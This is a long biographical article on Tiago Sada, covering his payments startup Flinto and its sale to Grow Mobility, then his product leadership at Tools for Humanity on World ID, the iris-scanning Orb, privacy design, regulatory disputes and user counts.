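# Tiago Sada: career and role as head of product at Tools for Humanity

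## Who Tiago Sada is, and his career before Tools for Humanity

Tiago Sada is a Mexican product executive and the chief product officer of Tools for Humanity, which Sam Altman, Alex Blania and Max Novendstern founded in 2019. Fortune (2025) gave him that title in November 2025, as did the host of theCUBE's video interview *Tiago Sada, Tools for Humanity* (2025). An earlier speaker biography, Blockworks' *Tiago Sada*, lists him as head of product, engineering and design. Before joining the company, he ran a payments app, Flinto, for about two years and sold it to a scooter business.

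Tools for Humanity develops World, an identity and payments network called Worldcoin until October 2024. World is built around proof of personhood, which it calls "proof of human". This is evidence that an account belongs to one real person who has not already opened another. Users get it by visiting an Orb, a camera device that photographs their eyes and face and checks that they are living humans who have not enrolled before. Each user then receives a World ID, a credential that a website or app can check without learning the holder's name. The World ID is kept in World App, a phone app that is also a digital wallet. Sada told theCUBE that the visit takes about 30 seconds and compared it to collecting a driving licence from a government office, although a licence, unlike a World ID, carries the holder's name. He said people can download the app and start using it before visiting an Orb,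 but most of its functions stay locked until they do.

### Robotics

Sada grew up in Mexico and was building robots with friends at 14, according to ChainCatcher's *What is inside the sphere* (2023), a translated repost of a CoinDesk feature whose writer met Sada in Berlin. CoinDesk's *The Tech Guru Behind Worldcoin*, a question-and-answer piece, says he "became an expert in robotics" and won a scholarship to study in the United States. Sada told theCUBE, more modestly, that he came from Mexico to study robotics engineering and dropped out halfway through to start a financial technology company in Latin America. He named neither the university nor the year, but the company, Flinto, was founded in 2017, which puts his departure at around that time.

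Sada himself seems to be the only source for all of this, including the scholarship and the half-finished degree. CoinDesk calls him an "expert", but half a degree is weak evidence for that. Flinto consisted of a phone app and a network of shops, and did not require robots.

### Flinto and Y Combinator

Y Combinator is a Californian programme that invests small sums in a large batch of young companies twice a year. Its directory entry for the company, *Flinto*, lists three founders: Sada as chief executive, Alonso Garcia Molina as chief technology officer, and Eugenio Sánchez Rabiella as head of marketing. They started the company in Mexico City in 2017 and took it through the Winter 2018 batch. The entry also carries a headline from 27 June 2018 about a $1.5 million pre-seed round, a small early investment that usually pays for building a first product.

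The company appears under two names. Y Combinator's *10 Companies From YC Winter 2018* (2018), a blog post of 14 March, describes a Mexican payments app called Flint, while the funding headline three months later uses Flinto. The batch, country and product all match, so this is one company. The founders probably changed the name that spring, unless Y Combinator later updated the headline.

Sada also met Altman, then Y Combinator's president, through the programme. He told theCUBE that they met in 2017, but in his profile on Superpeer, a site for paid video calls, *Tiago Sada*, he wrote that Flinto went through the programme in 2018, which matches its batch. The most likely explanation is that the two could have met during selection in late 2017, since Y Combinator usually chooses its winter batch the autumn before. Sada may also have misremembered the date by a few months, as he was speaking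 eight years later.

### How the app worked

The 2018 blog post likened Flinto to Alipay, the Chinese phone-payment service, except that Flinto took cash. The ChainCatcher text calls it "Venmo for Mexico", after the American app for sending money to friends. Users could pay each other and merchants. *Grow Mobility Merges with Flinto* (2019), a note from the Latin American investors' association LAVCA, adds that they could also pay bills and buy phone credit. A report by Atkins (2019), *Grin-Yellow merger, Grow Mobility incorporates payments app Flinto*, lists "text messaging" among the features. That looks like a misreading, since LAVCA says users could add minutes and text messages to a phone, which means topping up a prepaid plan.

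Unlike ordinary payment apps, Flinto let users deposit and withdraw cash at any merchant that accepted payment through the app. Those other apps draw on a bank account or card, so a person with neither has no way to load them.

Suppose Ana, who has no bank account, wants to send 200 pesos to her brother in another town. She gives a corner shop 500 pesos in cash, and the shop transfers 500 pesos from its balance in the app to hers. She then sends 200 pesos to her brother's phone. A restaurant that takes Flinto gives him 200 pesos in cash, and his balance moves to the restaurant. If the shop began with 1,000 pesos in the app, the balances change as follows.

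| Step | Ana | Brother | Corner shop | Restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Ana deposits 500 in cash | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Ana sends 200 | 300 | 200 | 500 | 0 |
| Brother withdraws 200 in cash | 300 | 0 | 500 | 200 |

The electronic total stays the same while cash goes into one shop's till and comes out of another's, and neither Ana nor her brother needs a bank. The names, sums and bookkeeping in this example are invented. Y Combinator described the deposits and withdrawals at shops but did not explain how Flinto settled accounts with the merchants, or whether anyone paid a fee. Any scheme of this type, though, has to keep its accounts in roughly this way.

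A shop might agree because it accumulates electronic money when it sells groceries through the app, and a customer who deposits cash turns some of that balance back into notes. But a wallet like this is of little use until many shops accept it, and shops have little reason to accept it until many customers have it. A shop also can't pay out withdrawals when its till is empty. It is unknown how far Flinto got with this problem. Neither the 2018 blog post nor the reports by LAVCA and Atkins a year later give the number of users or shops.

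Flinto's potential market was large. Y Combinator wrote that almost 60% of Mexican adults had no bank account, which was the whole case for accepting cash. *The Improved Framework for Investment in Mexican Fintech Companies* (Lemus and Pérez, 2018) gives a much lower figure, 32%, for adults who used no traditional financial institution in 2015, but that figure leaves out people who deal with a lender or an insurer and still have no bank account. Y Combinator's figure is the better guide for a payments app, although Y Combinator had invested in Flinto and gave the figure in a paragraph meant to promote it.

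At Flinto, Sada also came to distrust document checks. Financial companies must confirm who their customers are, a requirement called "know your customer" (KYC), and many hire outside firms to do it. In a 2025 interview with theCUBE, Sada said a person could get past most of those firms by printing a picture of somebody's ID from Google Images and holding it up on a piece of cardboard. He gave no figures and was arguing for a rival method, so this is an anecdote from an interested party. It is also the only concrete lesson from Flinto that he connects to his later work on identity.

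### A scooter company buys a wallet

Grow Mobility bought Flinto less than a year after the pre-seed round. Grin, a Mexican scooter startup, and Yellow, a Brazilian one that also had bicycles, had merged in January 2019 to form Grow. Both rented out their vehicles through phone apps. Grow raised $150 million and had more than 100,000 scooters and 35,000 bicycles, which made it the third-largest electric scooter company in the world, according to Miramontes (2019) in *Grin and Yellow merge to create a colorful mobility giant*.

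Grow planned to enter payments from the beginning. ITS International's *Latin American micromobility firms merge to form Grow* (February 2019) mentions Grow's plan to build its own digital payments platform. LatAm List's *Grin and Yellow merge, raise US$150M to expand across Latin America* reported that the investors and executives wanted a broader platform for many kinds of purchase, modeled on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app through which people also shop and pay.

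Scooter riders unlock the vehicle with a phone, and nobody is there to take cash, so a person without a card needs a digital wallet to ride. Jonathan Lewy, a co-founder of Grin, made this argument when the Flinto deal became public on 5 June 2019. In remarks that LAVCA reprinted, he said that in Latin America the wallet "is not an add-on" but the only way to bring people without bank accounts onto the platform, and "the future of the company". Flinto had a working wallet that accepted cash deposits. Grow was buying a team as well as a product, since Lewy spoke of bringing Flinto in "to develop the wallet".

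Under the plan, riders would first be able to pay with Flinto inside the Grow app. Grow would then find more uses for the wallet within its own services and retire the Flinto brand. Flinto's founders presented this as an opportunity, citing "the powerful combination of payments and transportation" in a website statement that Atkins quoted. On Superpeer, Sada described the aim as a single "superapp" for Latin America, which is close to the WeChat idea.

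Accounts of the deal differ on who bought Flinto, and even on whether anybody bought it. The headline in Y Combinator's directory has Grin acquiring the app, and Sada's profiles on Superpeer and Blockworks name Grin too. LAVCA wrote of a merger with Grow Mobility, as did LatAm List's *Grow Mobility merges with Flinto* (2019) and PYMNTS's *Grow Mobility Merges With Payment Startup Flinto*. Grow is the more accurate answer. Grin had been part of the Grow group since January, but the group had kept the old brands and apps running, and the man who spoke for the deal was a founder of Grin, so the older name was a natural shorthand. (It was also a familiar name at Y Combinator. Y Combinator's *Grin* shows that the scooter company went through the programme in Summer 2018, one batch after Flinto, and that it too had its base in Mexico City.)

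The "merger" was in effect an acquisition. A company with $1.5 million of early funding joined a group that had just raised a hundred times as much and planned to drop the smaller company's name. Sada speaks of selling the company, and Y Combinator lists it as acquired. LAVCA, LatAm List and PYMNTS all relied on the same TechCrunch story, so their reports don't independently confirm the details. LAVCA and Atkins give no price, so it is unclear whether the founders did well out of the sale.

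### Grow's decline, and what Sada did there

Grow began to shrink within about eight months. It left 14 Brazilian cities at the start of February 2020, according to LatAm List's *grow mobility*, a running list of news on the company. Contxto, a news site on Latin American startups, repeated a report of around 600 layoffs across the region, which Grow did not confirm. If the report was right, the cut was severe, since the group had employed 1,100 people a year earlier. Lewy, by then Grow's chief executive, called the restructuring difficult but necessary.

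In March the company confirmed that it was talking to a possible buyer. The same day, the Colombian delivery company Rappi removed Grin scooters from its app. A Grow spokeswoman denied that the two events were linked. Later that month LatAm List reported that the possible buyer was Peixe, an e-commerce company. *Grow's woes* (González Ormerod, 2020) concludes that renting out scooters and bicycles rarely makes money by itself and can work only as part of a broader business. Lewy had hoped the wallet would help create roughly that kind of business, but the article does not mention the wallet.

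Those talks did not keep Grow out of court. TTR Data's *Grow Mobility files for bankruptcy in São Paulo with BRL 40m debt* records the filing, for debts of 40 million Brazilian reais (about €6.5 million). "Bankruptcy" is a rough translation of *recuperação judicial*, the term in the Portuguese headline. In this procedure, a court supervises a company while it tries to keep trading and agree a repayment plan with its creditors.

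Sada's work in this period is the least documented of his career. He told theCUBE that after the sale he worked on "scaling that throughout all of Latin America", and named Brazil, Colombia, Peru and Uruguay. Grow operated in all four, so his account is consistent with work on a wallet inside Grow's apps. Y Combinator's page on Grin also describes the company as a "mobility and payments platform", which suggests that payments became part of its business, or at least of how it presented itself. But Sada gave no job title, dates or numbers. "All of Latin America" also seems unlikely, since only about eight months passed between the Flinto deal and Grow's retreat in Brazil. He may well have launched the wallet in several countries in that time, but his summary isn't enough evidence that it was widely used in any of them.

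The failure of Flinto's parent company, Grow, is weak evidence about how good Flinto was. González Ormerod attributes Grow's trouble to the economics of renting out vehicles. A wallet that depended on those vehicles for its customers would have suffered too.

Cryptocurrency did not attract Sada at first because people without technical knowledge could not get started with it, according to ChainCatcher. When he asked them to install MetaMask, a crypto wallet that runs as a browser extension, they got stuck. This was a serious objection for him, since customers had used his last product by handing cash to a shopkeeper. He told theCUBE that he was about to start another company when he ran into Altman again, together with Blania, and heard about their project. He had joined it by December 2021, two and a half years after the sale of Flinto, when BuzzFeed News placed him at a Worldcoin retreat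 in Dubai as "a product and engineering lead".

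## Joining Tools for Humanity and building Worldcoin, to October 2024

Sada probably joined Tools for Humanity in 2020 or early 2021. Altman and Blania told him about the project together, so he can't have joined before Blania did. Blania told an audience at OpenAI in late 2023 that he had started on Worldcoin three and a half years earlier, about six months after Altman, which means he started in the first half of 2020. In the same talk he recalled the "super early days", when he or Sada would take an Orb to Norway, Kenya, Argentina or Chile and sign people up. Sada had joined by the time of the Dubai retreat in December 2021 at the latest, because BuzzFeed News gave his earliest known title in its account of that retreat.

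In 2025, Sada gave theCUBE two reasons for joining. The first was the need to tell humans from AI online, a problem that "wasn't immediately present back then" but would arrive if AI developed as the founders expected. The second was that, after years of building financial products, he had concluded that the usual way of building them was broken. Worldcoin promised both an identity check and a currency. Both ideas looked more promising in 2025 than they had in 2020, so hindsight may have shaped his account. The second reason is consistent with his work at his previous company, which had relied on corner shops to get cash into an app.

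### Why the team built the Orb

Sada told theCUBE that nobody wakes up wanting to build a new hardware device and spread it all over the world, and that the team first tried everything else it could think of. Blania also said that an Orb was the last thing they had planned, and that they built versions of each main alternative before settling on it.

Sada dismissed email checks, phone checks and CAPTCHAs (puzzles websites use to block bots) because AI now beats them easily. Even before AI could do that, these checks couldn't show how many different people had passed them, because one person could hold ten email addresses.

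He had three objections to identity documents. First, he said, more than half of the world's population has no ID that a company can verify digitally. Second, a document exposes its holder's name, picture, date of birth and often address, which Tools for Humanity did not want to store. Third, documents are easy to fake. The cardboard trick he remembered from Flinto was crude, but a forger can now add a deepfake of a matching face. In early 2024 he made a broader and much less believable claim to CriptoNoticias, a Spanish-language cryptocurrency site, that more than half of humanity has no ID at all.

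The team also considered systems in which people vouch for each other, but dropped them. Sada gave no reason, but Blania said he had met teams from the large social networks and concluded that such systems fail as soon as money is at stake. Someone who can profit from each account has an incentive to create a hundred and have them endorse one another.

That left biometrics. A phone that unlocks by face compares one face with one stored template, while Worldcoin has to compare each newcomer with everybody already enrolled. A face scanner that confused two strangers once in a million comparisons would be excellent for a phone, but with a database of ten million people it would produce about ten false matches for every newcomer, and hardly anyone could sign up. The iris carries more detail than a face or a fingerprint. Sada told Guzman (2023), in *How Worldcoin Is Solving Digital Identity*,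 that it has enough to tell up to ten billion people apart.

The case against documents is weaker than he suggested, because the Orb excluded people too. Blania had about 300 devices in use in late 2023 and wanted 50,000. In most of the world, people without passports also had no Orb nearby. The company later softened its position, and by April 2026 World ID also accepted selfies and government documents as other levels of verification, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026).

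### From the Orb to another app

Suppose a user named Marta in Buenos Aires signs up in late 2023. She installs World App, which creates two pairs of keys on her phone, one for her cryptocurrency wallet and one for her World ID. Each key is a long number, and the secret key in each pair stays on the phone. At the Orb, she holds up a QR code containing the public key from her World ID pair.

The Orb's sensors and seven neural networks check that she is a living person. It photographs her eyes in infrared and computes an iris code for each, a string of 12,800 bits (ones and zeros). A second string, the mask, marks bits to ignore because an eyelash was in the way. All of this happens inside the device, and Sada emphasises this local processing. By default the Orb then deletes the photographs, but it signs the iris codes and sends them to a server.

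The server must now check whether Marta has enrolled before. Two scans of the same eye never match perfectly, so the server counts the bits that differ between her code and a stored one, then divides by the number of bits that both masks leave usable. Suppose 10,000 bits are usable and a ratio below 0.35 counts as a match (both figures are invented). If the stored code came from Marta's own eye, perhaps 2,000 bits would differ, giving a ratio of 0.2, and the server would turn her away. Codes from two different people differ in roughly half their bits, so a ratio near 0.5 means a different eye. *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) explains that the system tries 31 slightly rotated versions of the code for each eye, to avoid missing a match because of a tilted head. For two eyes, that makes 62 comparisons for every person on file.

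If nothing matches, Tools for Humanity adds the public half of Marta's World ID pair to a list on a blockchain. The list does not include her iris code or her name, which she never had to give.

In 2023 users could opt in to "data custody", which let the project keep encrypted copies of their photographs so that it could update its iris algorithm without scanning users again. Under the later arrangement that Sada described to theCUBE, the Orb encrypts the data, sends it to the user's phone and deletes its own copy.

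Marta now wants to show Discord, the chat service, that she is a real person. Her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof that, roughly, she holds the secret key to one of the entries on the list. Discord can check the proof without learning which entry is hers. To stop her from opening a second verified account, the proof also includes a number computed from her secret key and Discord's identifier. Discord would notice if she tried again, because the number would be the same. Another app would get a different number, so the two companies can't match their records. Sada compared the result to a passport stamp that "says nothing about who you are" in *Worldcoin's Head of Product*, an interview with Abrams (2023) for the media outlet Coinage.

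Discord learns only that someone holds a key that a human once registered. Cryptography Engineering (2023), a cryptographer's blog, pointed out that people can therefore sell their World IDs after the scan. The buyer might well be running a bot.

### Splitting up the iris codes

Until 2024 a single central database held the iris codes, so one successful break-in could have exposed all of them. On the day Worldcoin launched, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, proposed storing the codes in a multi-party computation system, in which several computers each hold pieces that are meaningless alone (*What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?*, 2023). Worldcoin put such a system into production in March 2024 and deleted the old system in May, CriptoNoticias reported.

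Bloemen and colleagues, some of whom worked for the Worldcoin Foundation, which looks after the protocol, published a three-computer design. If one position in Marta's code has the value 1, the Orb picks two random numbers, say 40,000 and 12,345, and adds a third, 13,192, to bring the total to 65,537. The arithmetic wraps round at 65,536, as a clock does at 12, so the total counts as 1. In the basic version of the scheme, each computer stores two of the three numbers. Those two reveal nothing about the value without the third, but any two computers together could recover it.

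The computers can still compare codes. The design writes each usable bit as 1 or −1 and each masked bit as 0, then multiplies two codes position by position and adds up the results. Matching bits contribute 1 and differing bits −1. Two codes count as the same eye when

total > (1 − 2 × cut-off) × usable bits.

With Marta's figures, the right-hand side is 0.3 × 10,000, or 3,000. A second scan of her own eye would score 8,000 − 2,000 = 6,000, and a scan of a stranger's would score about zero. The computers do this calculation on their pieces, exchange only randomised messages, and can reveal only the final yes or no.

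The difficulty was speed. Checking one newcomer against ten million people requires 620 million comparisons, which would take 15 minutes at the 690,000 a second that the researchers achieved on one processor core. With eight powerful graphics chips for each of the three parties, they reached 4.29 billion a second, which cuts the check to about a seventh of a second.

The Worldcoin Foundation advertised the new system as having "perfect secrecy", meaning that no amount of computing power, even from a quantum computer, can extract a code from one party's share. This is true, but the three-computer design also relies on the operators following the procedure and on no two of them pooling their data. The protection therefore depends on who the operators are. In its announcement, the Foundation said only that "multiple parties" held the shares.

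### Is it more private than Facebook?

Sada's claims about privacy grew stronger over time. In July 2023, comparing the Orb with document checks, he told Abrams it was "the most private thing we could come up with". In early 2024 he told CriptoNoticias that the project was more private than Facebook, Google or TikTok, and that it was the most private system its readers had ever used.

The first claim is sound, because a document check reveals a name and birth date and an Orb scan requires neither. The broader claim also holds for signing in to other services. When a person logs in to a website through Google, Google learns which site it was, whereas the zero-knowledge proof hides Marta's visit to Discord from Tools for Humanity as well.

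Unlike joining Facebook, enrolment requires an iris scan, and nobody can replace a leaked iris as they would a password. According to Cryptography Engineering, in 2023 Tools for Humanity's database linked each iris code to the public half of a World ID, and perhaps to a phone number or email address if the user had supplied one. Someone who obtained both the database and a scan of Marta's eye could have learned that she had joined. Buterin also noted this risk and added that iris codes might reveal sex, ethnicity or some medical conditions, though he thought the leak small and the privacy "sufficient".

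Sada's supporting arguments were weaker than the design. He told CriptoNoticias that there was "no information to hack" because nothing was stored. That was true of the Orb's memory, but the iris codes were on a server. He called the Orb fundamentally the same as Apple's Vision Pro headset, which also scans irises, but the headset checks its owner against a template on the device, without a database of other people's irises. He also argued that irises aren't sensitive because anybody can extract one from an Instagram photo. An ordinary snapshot is a poor substitute for a close infrared image, but if he was right, the risk Buterin described would be worse, because anyone with a photo of Marta could look her up.

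In the CoinDesk feature that ChainCatcher translated, he also said that AI-generated eye data let the team train its software on relatively little real data. BuzzFeed News reported, however, that the company had stored almost half a million iris scans for training during the test phase.

Cryptography Engineering offers the best outside test of the project, because its author looked for a scandal and mostly didn't find one. He began "100% convinced" that the project was an excuse to build a valuable biometric database and ended about 40% convinced. He still would not have his own eyes scanned. His remaining worries included theft, a future change of business plan, and timing. If a new user's key appears on the blockchain moments after a scan, an observer can guess whose it is. Splitting the iris codes made theft much harder but did not address the timing problem.

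Buterin worried more about the hardware, because outsiders can't confirm that an Orb has no hidden back door, and a dishonest manufacturer could create unlimited fake people. In the week of the launch, Sada told Abrams that a company's promise not to be evil deserves scrutiny, and that Worldcoin believed in "not being able to be evil", with every part open and verifiable.

That was still an aim in December 2023. Tools for Humanity had published the Orb's designs but was still its only maker, according to Fortune (2023). The company released the software in stages, as the title of Blockworks' *Worldcoin continues gradual open sourcing by sharing Orb core code* indicates. Even publishing everything wouldn't prove that a particular Orb runs the published code. Regular inspections of the devices, which the team proposed, would help more.

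### Four launches and a longer title

Sada usually gave the interviews when the company had something to announce. He appeared repeatedly on CoinDesk's daily programme *First Mover*, and CoinDesk lists appearances for four releases between May 2023 and spring 2024.

| Date | Release | What it added | Sada's title |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | World App | A wallet and World ID in one phone app | Head of product |
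| July 2023 | WLD and the main network | A tradable token and a full public launch | Head of product |
| December 2023 | World ID 2.0 | Use of World ID in well-known outside apps | Head of product |
| April 2024 | World Chain (announcement) | A blockchain of the project's own | Head of product, engineering and design |

World App was the project's first consumer product and the closest to Sada's earlier work. It was his solution for the people who had got stuck installing MetaMask. CoinDesk's writer tried it in Berlin and, apart from the eye scan, found it the smoothest introduction to cryptocurrency in more than five years.

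The July launch was much bigger. Blania said the company sent half its staff around the world, including the human resources team, who scanned eyes in Tokyo. He said queues sometimes reached thousands of people. According to Fortune (2025), Americans could get a World ID but no tokens because the company feared US regulators.

World ID 2.0 gave people a reason to keep the credential after collecting their tokens. Sada told CriptoNoticias that the December integrations covered Reddit, Discord, Telegram and the Latin American marketplace MercadoLibre. He also said the system might one day cover its costs through a small fee that platforms would pay the network for each verification.

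World Chain is a "layer 2", a blockchain that processes its own transactions and relies on Ethereum for security. Worldcoin had been using another organization's layer 2, Optimism. According to CoinDesk's *Why Worldcoin Is Launching a Layer 2*, the new chain would have lower fees and faster transactions. Asked to describe it in one sentence, Sada told CoinDesk it was "designed for humans". The launch took months, and in August 2024 the payments company Unlimit was still planning to support the chain, according to Mexico Business News.

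Sada's title expanded between the December release and the CriptoNoticias interview in early 2024, though design may be the only new part. BuzzFeed News had already called him an engineering lead in his first known role, and the writer who visited Berlin in 2023 called him head of product and engineering. He did not run everything under the expanded title for long. Biometric Update reported that in July 2024 the company hired Rich Heley, formerly of Apple, Meta and Tesla, to lead development of the Orb, and Ajay Patel, from Google Payments, to lead product strategy for World ID.

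### Free tokens and unhappy regulators

Most new users got 25 WLD, worth around US$50 in the weeks after the launch, for a scan. The Conversation quoted people in a Kenyan queue who told the BBC they had come because they were broke, and one who wasn't worried about the data "as long as the money comes". Critics compared the payment to a bribe. The objection is serious because consent to a biometric scan means less when the person needs the money.

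Sada defended the giveaway as fair. He told CriptoNoticias that if Bitcoin had begun by giving every person one coin, its wealth would have spread widely and more people would use it today. He likened Worldcoin to a member-owned cooperative. This is a reasonable case for handing out tokens, but it does not address the problem of consent.

Other critics doubted that the token was a fair deal. WLD fell from $3.15 to $2.23 within days of its launch, according to DL News, and traders worried about the project's arrangements with market makers, the firms that hold large stocks of a token to keep trading smooth. When CriptoNoticias asked how the network could decentralise while ten wallets held most of the tokens, Sada replied that more than 75% were set aside for the public, a plan for future distribution that didn't address the current concentration. He was more evasive about two early backers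 that had since collapsed, the exchange FTX and the fund Three Arrows Capital, and praised the quality of the community instead.

Regulators began to act within days of the launch. The French and British data protection authorities opened inquiries in July 2023, and Kenya suspended sign-ups in August. Sada discussed the Kenyan pause at a TechCrunch conference that September, in an interview released as Chain Reaction's *Are you a Worldcoin skeptic?* (2023). A few months later he told CriptoNoticias that no country had banned Worldcoin or asked it to leave. He may not have counted a suspension as a ban, but his answer gave readers little indication that Kenya had stopped the scans.

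He added that governments "relax" once they investigate and find that no private data is stored. But soon afterwards, on 6 March 2024, Spain ordered Worldcoin to stop collecting biometric data for three months, and Portugal issued a similar order later that month. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ruled in May that the project had broken local law. Kenya best supports his view, since its criminal investigators dropped their inquiry in June.

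Portugal's complaints included scans of children, an issue CriptoNoticias had also raised with Sada about Spain. He replied that Worldcoin did not admit minors, "period". Users had to declare in the app that they were adults, signs at the Orbs gave the age limit, and operators asked people to confirm their age aloud. He compared this to buying a beer, where a customer with a fake ID might also get through. But a barman can ask for ID, while Worldcoin's operators had to accept the age a teenager gave, because the project had chosen not to look at documents for the privacy reasons Sada gave when he explained the Orb.

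In September 2024, the transparency institute in Mexico, Sada's own country, opened an investigation into the same complaint. Mexico News Daily's *Worldcoin's iris-scanning orb* reported allegations that minors had taken part there too, and complaints from users who said their tokens had never arrived.

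## Chief product officer of World, October 2024 to December 2026

Worldcoin changed its name to World on 17 October 2024, at a San Francisco event hosted by Altman and Blania. The company said the old name no longer fitted because the project was growing and World ID had become more important, according to Coinlive's *A New Chapter for Worldcoin*. The token stayed, and new users still got 25 WLD, by then worth about $60.

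The company also presented a new Orb. World (2024) said in its press release that the device had an NVIDIA Jetson chip with nearly five times the AI performance of the old one. The gain is useful because the Orb is a camera that runs its checks on the device itself. Bloomberg's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin Gets a New Name, and New Hardware* (2024) reported the company's view that identity checks would become critical as deepfakes got better at mimicking people.

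La Nación's *“Soy muy fan del gobierno argentino”, dice el hombre detrás de Worldcoin* reported from the event that the company planned to open its first two permanent scanning sites, in Buenos Aires and in Mexico. Argentines would also be able to order an Orb to their home through Rappi, the delivery company that had dropped Grin's scooters from its app in 2020. A new version of World App would hold digital copies of passports and driving licences. The report attributes all of this to Blania or the company and does not mention Sada, so his part in the presentation is unclear.

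His promotion is hard to date. He was head of product, engineering and design in early 2024. By the middle of 2025, Blockworks called him chief product officer in an article about World Build, a developer programme whose first round he had helped judge that spring. *How World Network Wants to Change the World*, an episode of the podcast Raoul Pal: The Journey Man recorded on 6 August 2025, used the same title. The new title leaves out engineering and design, which may mean a narrower job or just a shorter name for the same job.

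### A fee for every scan

In November 2025 Sada told theCUBE that Tools for Humanity makes the Orbs and lends or rents them to local entrepreneurs, who earn a small fee for each person they verify. He said the company would probably fail if it tried to work out the right approach for every country by itself, because the right location for an Orb is a mall in some places and a coffee shop or the street in others. According to Sada, some operators run big halls that resemble a driving-licence office, but most rent space in a mall, where shoppers notice the Orb, ask what it is and sometimes sign up.

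Sada compared the operators to Bitcoin miners, who earn fees for the transactions they process. But miners can earn repeatedly from the same customers, while each person needs to enrol with an Orb only once. Suppose a stall costs $3,000 a month in rent and wages and the fee is $2 per person (both figures are invented). The operator needs 1,500 new people every month, or about 50 a day, to break even. This rewards speed and gives operators a reason to be lax about age limits, which depended on operators asking about age.

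An operator also has fewer people left to verify as more of a city's residents sign up. Sada said that between a quarter and a third of people in Lisbon, Kuala Lumpur and Buenos Aires had verified. In Buenos Aires he probably meant the city proper, which has about three million people, because a quarter of the wider urban area would be nearly four million, and a year earlier the company had counted only 2.2 million users in all of Argentina.

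### Counting the users

Sada also told theCUBE that World was about to pass 40 million people and close to 20 million of them had verified with an Orb. In a Fortune article the same month, *Sam Altman’s eye-scanning orb startup says employees should only care about work*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) put the number of scans at roughly 13 million.

The 40 million probably includes everyone with the app, since people can install it and use parts of it without a scan. That does not explain why one count of scanned people was 13 million and the other nearly 20 million. Two counts from the following spring help explain the difference. One is from *Inside Sam Altman's "Proof of Human" Co. 'Tools for Humanity'* in the investor newsletter Sourcery, and the other is from Axios.

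| Date | Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | About 6.6 million | World IDs, worked out from Argentina's one-third share | La Nación |
| November 2025 | About 13 million | Orb scans | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| November 2025 | Close to 20 million | People verified by Orb | Sada, on theCUBE |
| November 2025 | Almost 40 million | Everyone on the network | Sada, on theCUBE |
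| Spring 2026 | 38.4 million | World App users | Sourcery |
| April 2026 | 17.9 million | World ID sign-ups | Axios |

Both of Sada's figures look too high. Five months after the interview, the company reported 17.9 million sign-ups, and a running total should not fall. If sign-ups grew steadily between October 2024 and April 2026, there were about 15 million when he spoke. That is closer to Fortune's number, which may have been a few months old. "Close to 20 million" could perhaps describe 15 million, but few listeners would have guessed a number that low. The app had not reached 40 million users by the spring either.

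Other sources have confused the totals further. The notes to *How World ID is redefining internet identity*, a 2026 podcast with Sada, list a chapter on scaling to 40 million "verified humans", about twice the actual number. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* gives 450 million users, but in World's own post that figure was the number of times World ID had been used. The April figure of 17.9 million is the latest reliable count. According to Axios, the Wall Street Journal had reported a month earlier that only about 1.1 million of those users were in North America.

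### Dating, games and a government

A World ID is of little use unless other companies ask for it. Sada listed the partners that had signed up during 2025, starting with the games companies Razer and Mythical Games, which wanted to keep out bots and cheats. A banned player could not simply return under a new name, because the proof from a second account would carry the same number as the proof from the first. *Tiago Sada, chief product officer at Tools for Humanity*, a News Hub Asia photo caption from a World event in San Francisco called "At Last", also lists the payments company Visa.

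Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, was the best-known partner. Sada described fake profiles and deepfakes as a serious safety risk for dating apps. Tinder tried World ID in Japan first and extended it to the United States in April 2026, Axios reported. The check shows that a real person is behind a profile but does not verify what that person claims, such as being single.

Sada said that Taiwan's government had signed a memorandum of understanding for a pilot in which World ID would protect polls from manipulation. A year earlier, Blania had said that his talks with Taiwan were the most advanced of those with any government. World ID can stop people from voting twice without revealing who they are, but it does not show that a voter is Taiwanese. A poll restricted to citizens would therefore need a second credential, perhaps one of the digital passports that the company had promised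 for World App.

Sada gave his list of partners when theCUBE's interviewer asked about a possible partnership with OpenAI. He neither confirmed nor denied one, but predicted that every app and website would eventually rely on proof of human, and said that for any company she could name "the answer is probably yes". Altman's position at both companies made the question awkward, because OpenAI was making convincing fakes easier to produce while Tools for Humanity sold a defence against them. OpenAI released the video app Sora 2 in September 2025, and Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, pointed out that realistic fake videos of Altman soon filled its feed.

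### "You should just not be here"

Business Insider and then Fortune reported on the company's workplace culture in November 2025. The headline of the Fortune article, by Quiroz-Gutierrez, described a startup where employees should care only about work, "for the good of humanity", and anyone who felt otherwise "should just not be here". Sada defended the company on X. As a senior executive, he knew it well but also had an interest in its reputation.

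Several leaders left over the following months. In February, Miller (2026) named two of them in *Leadership Changes at Tools for Humanity and Their Implications*: Adrian Ludwig, the chief architect and security officer, and Damien Kieran, who ran legal and privacy. The heads of protocol, people, talent and product development also resigned, and Blania appointed interim replacements. Former employees blamed culture and leadership. The company replied that it held its departing staff in high regard and remained committed to its mission.

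Miller's short article on an investment website summarises other reports and does not name the former employees, so it is weak evidence about why any one person left. The number of departures is harder to dismiss. Vacancies in security and privacy are also a problem for a company that scans eyes. Blania was meanwhile launching a second company with Altman, Merge Labs, which works on brain-computer interfaces. Sada stayed, although the departing head of product development had presumably worked closely with him.

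### Proofs for people and for their software

In April 2026 World released a separate World ID app, which stores credentials and lets users log in to other services. World also upgraded the protocol behind World ID and began making it open source so that any app could build it in. Sada told Axios that World ID should work more like a replacement for CAPTCHA puzzles than a traditional identity system.

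Each company that uses World ID decides whether to ask for a selfie, a government document or an Orb scan. Sada had dismissed documents as evidence, though they may be good enough for a shop that only wants to slow down bots.

Sada told Axios that most residents of San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles would soon be within five to ten minutes of an Orb, and that San Francisco would get the home-visit service the company had piloted in Argentina.

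The April release included Concert Kit, which lets artists set aside tickets for verified humans. It addresses a problem Sada had complained about on theCUBE, that scalpers' bots take the tickets to Taylor Swift's concerts and fans then pay five or ten times the price, though no source credits him with the idea. Biometric Update reported that the band Thirty Seconds to Mars will set aside tickets this way on its 2027 tour.

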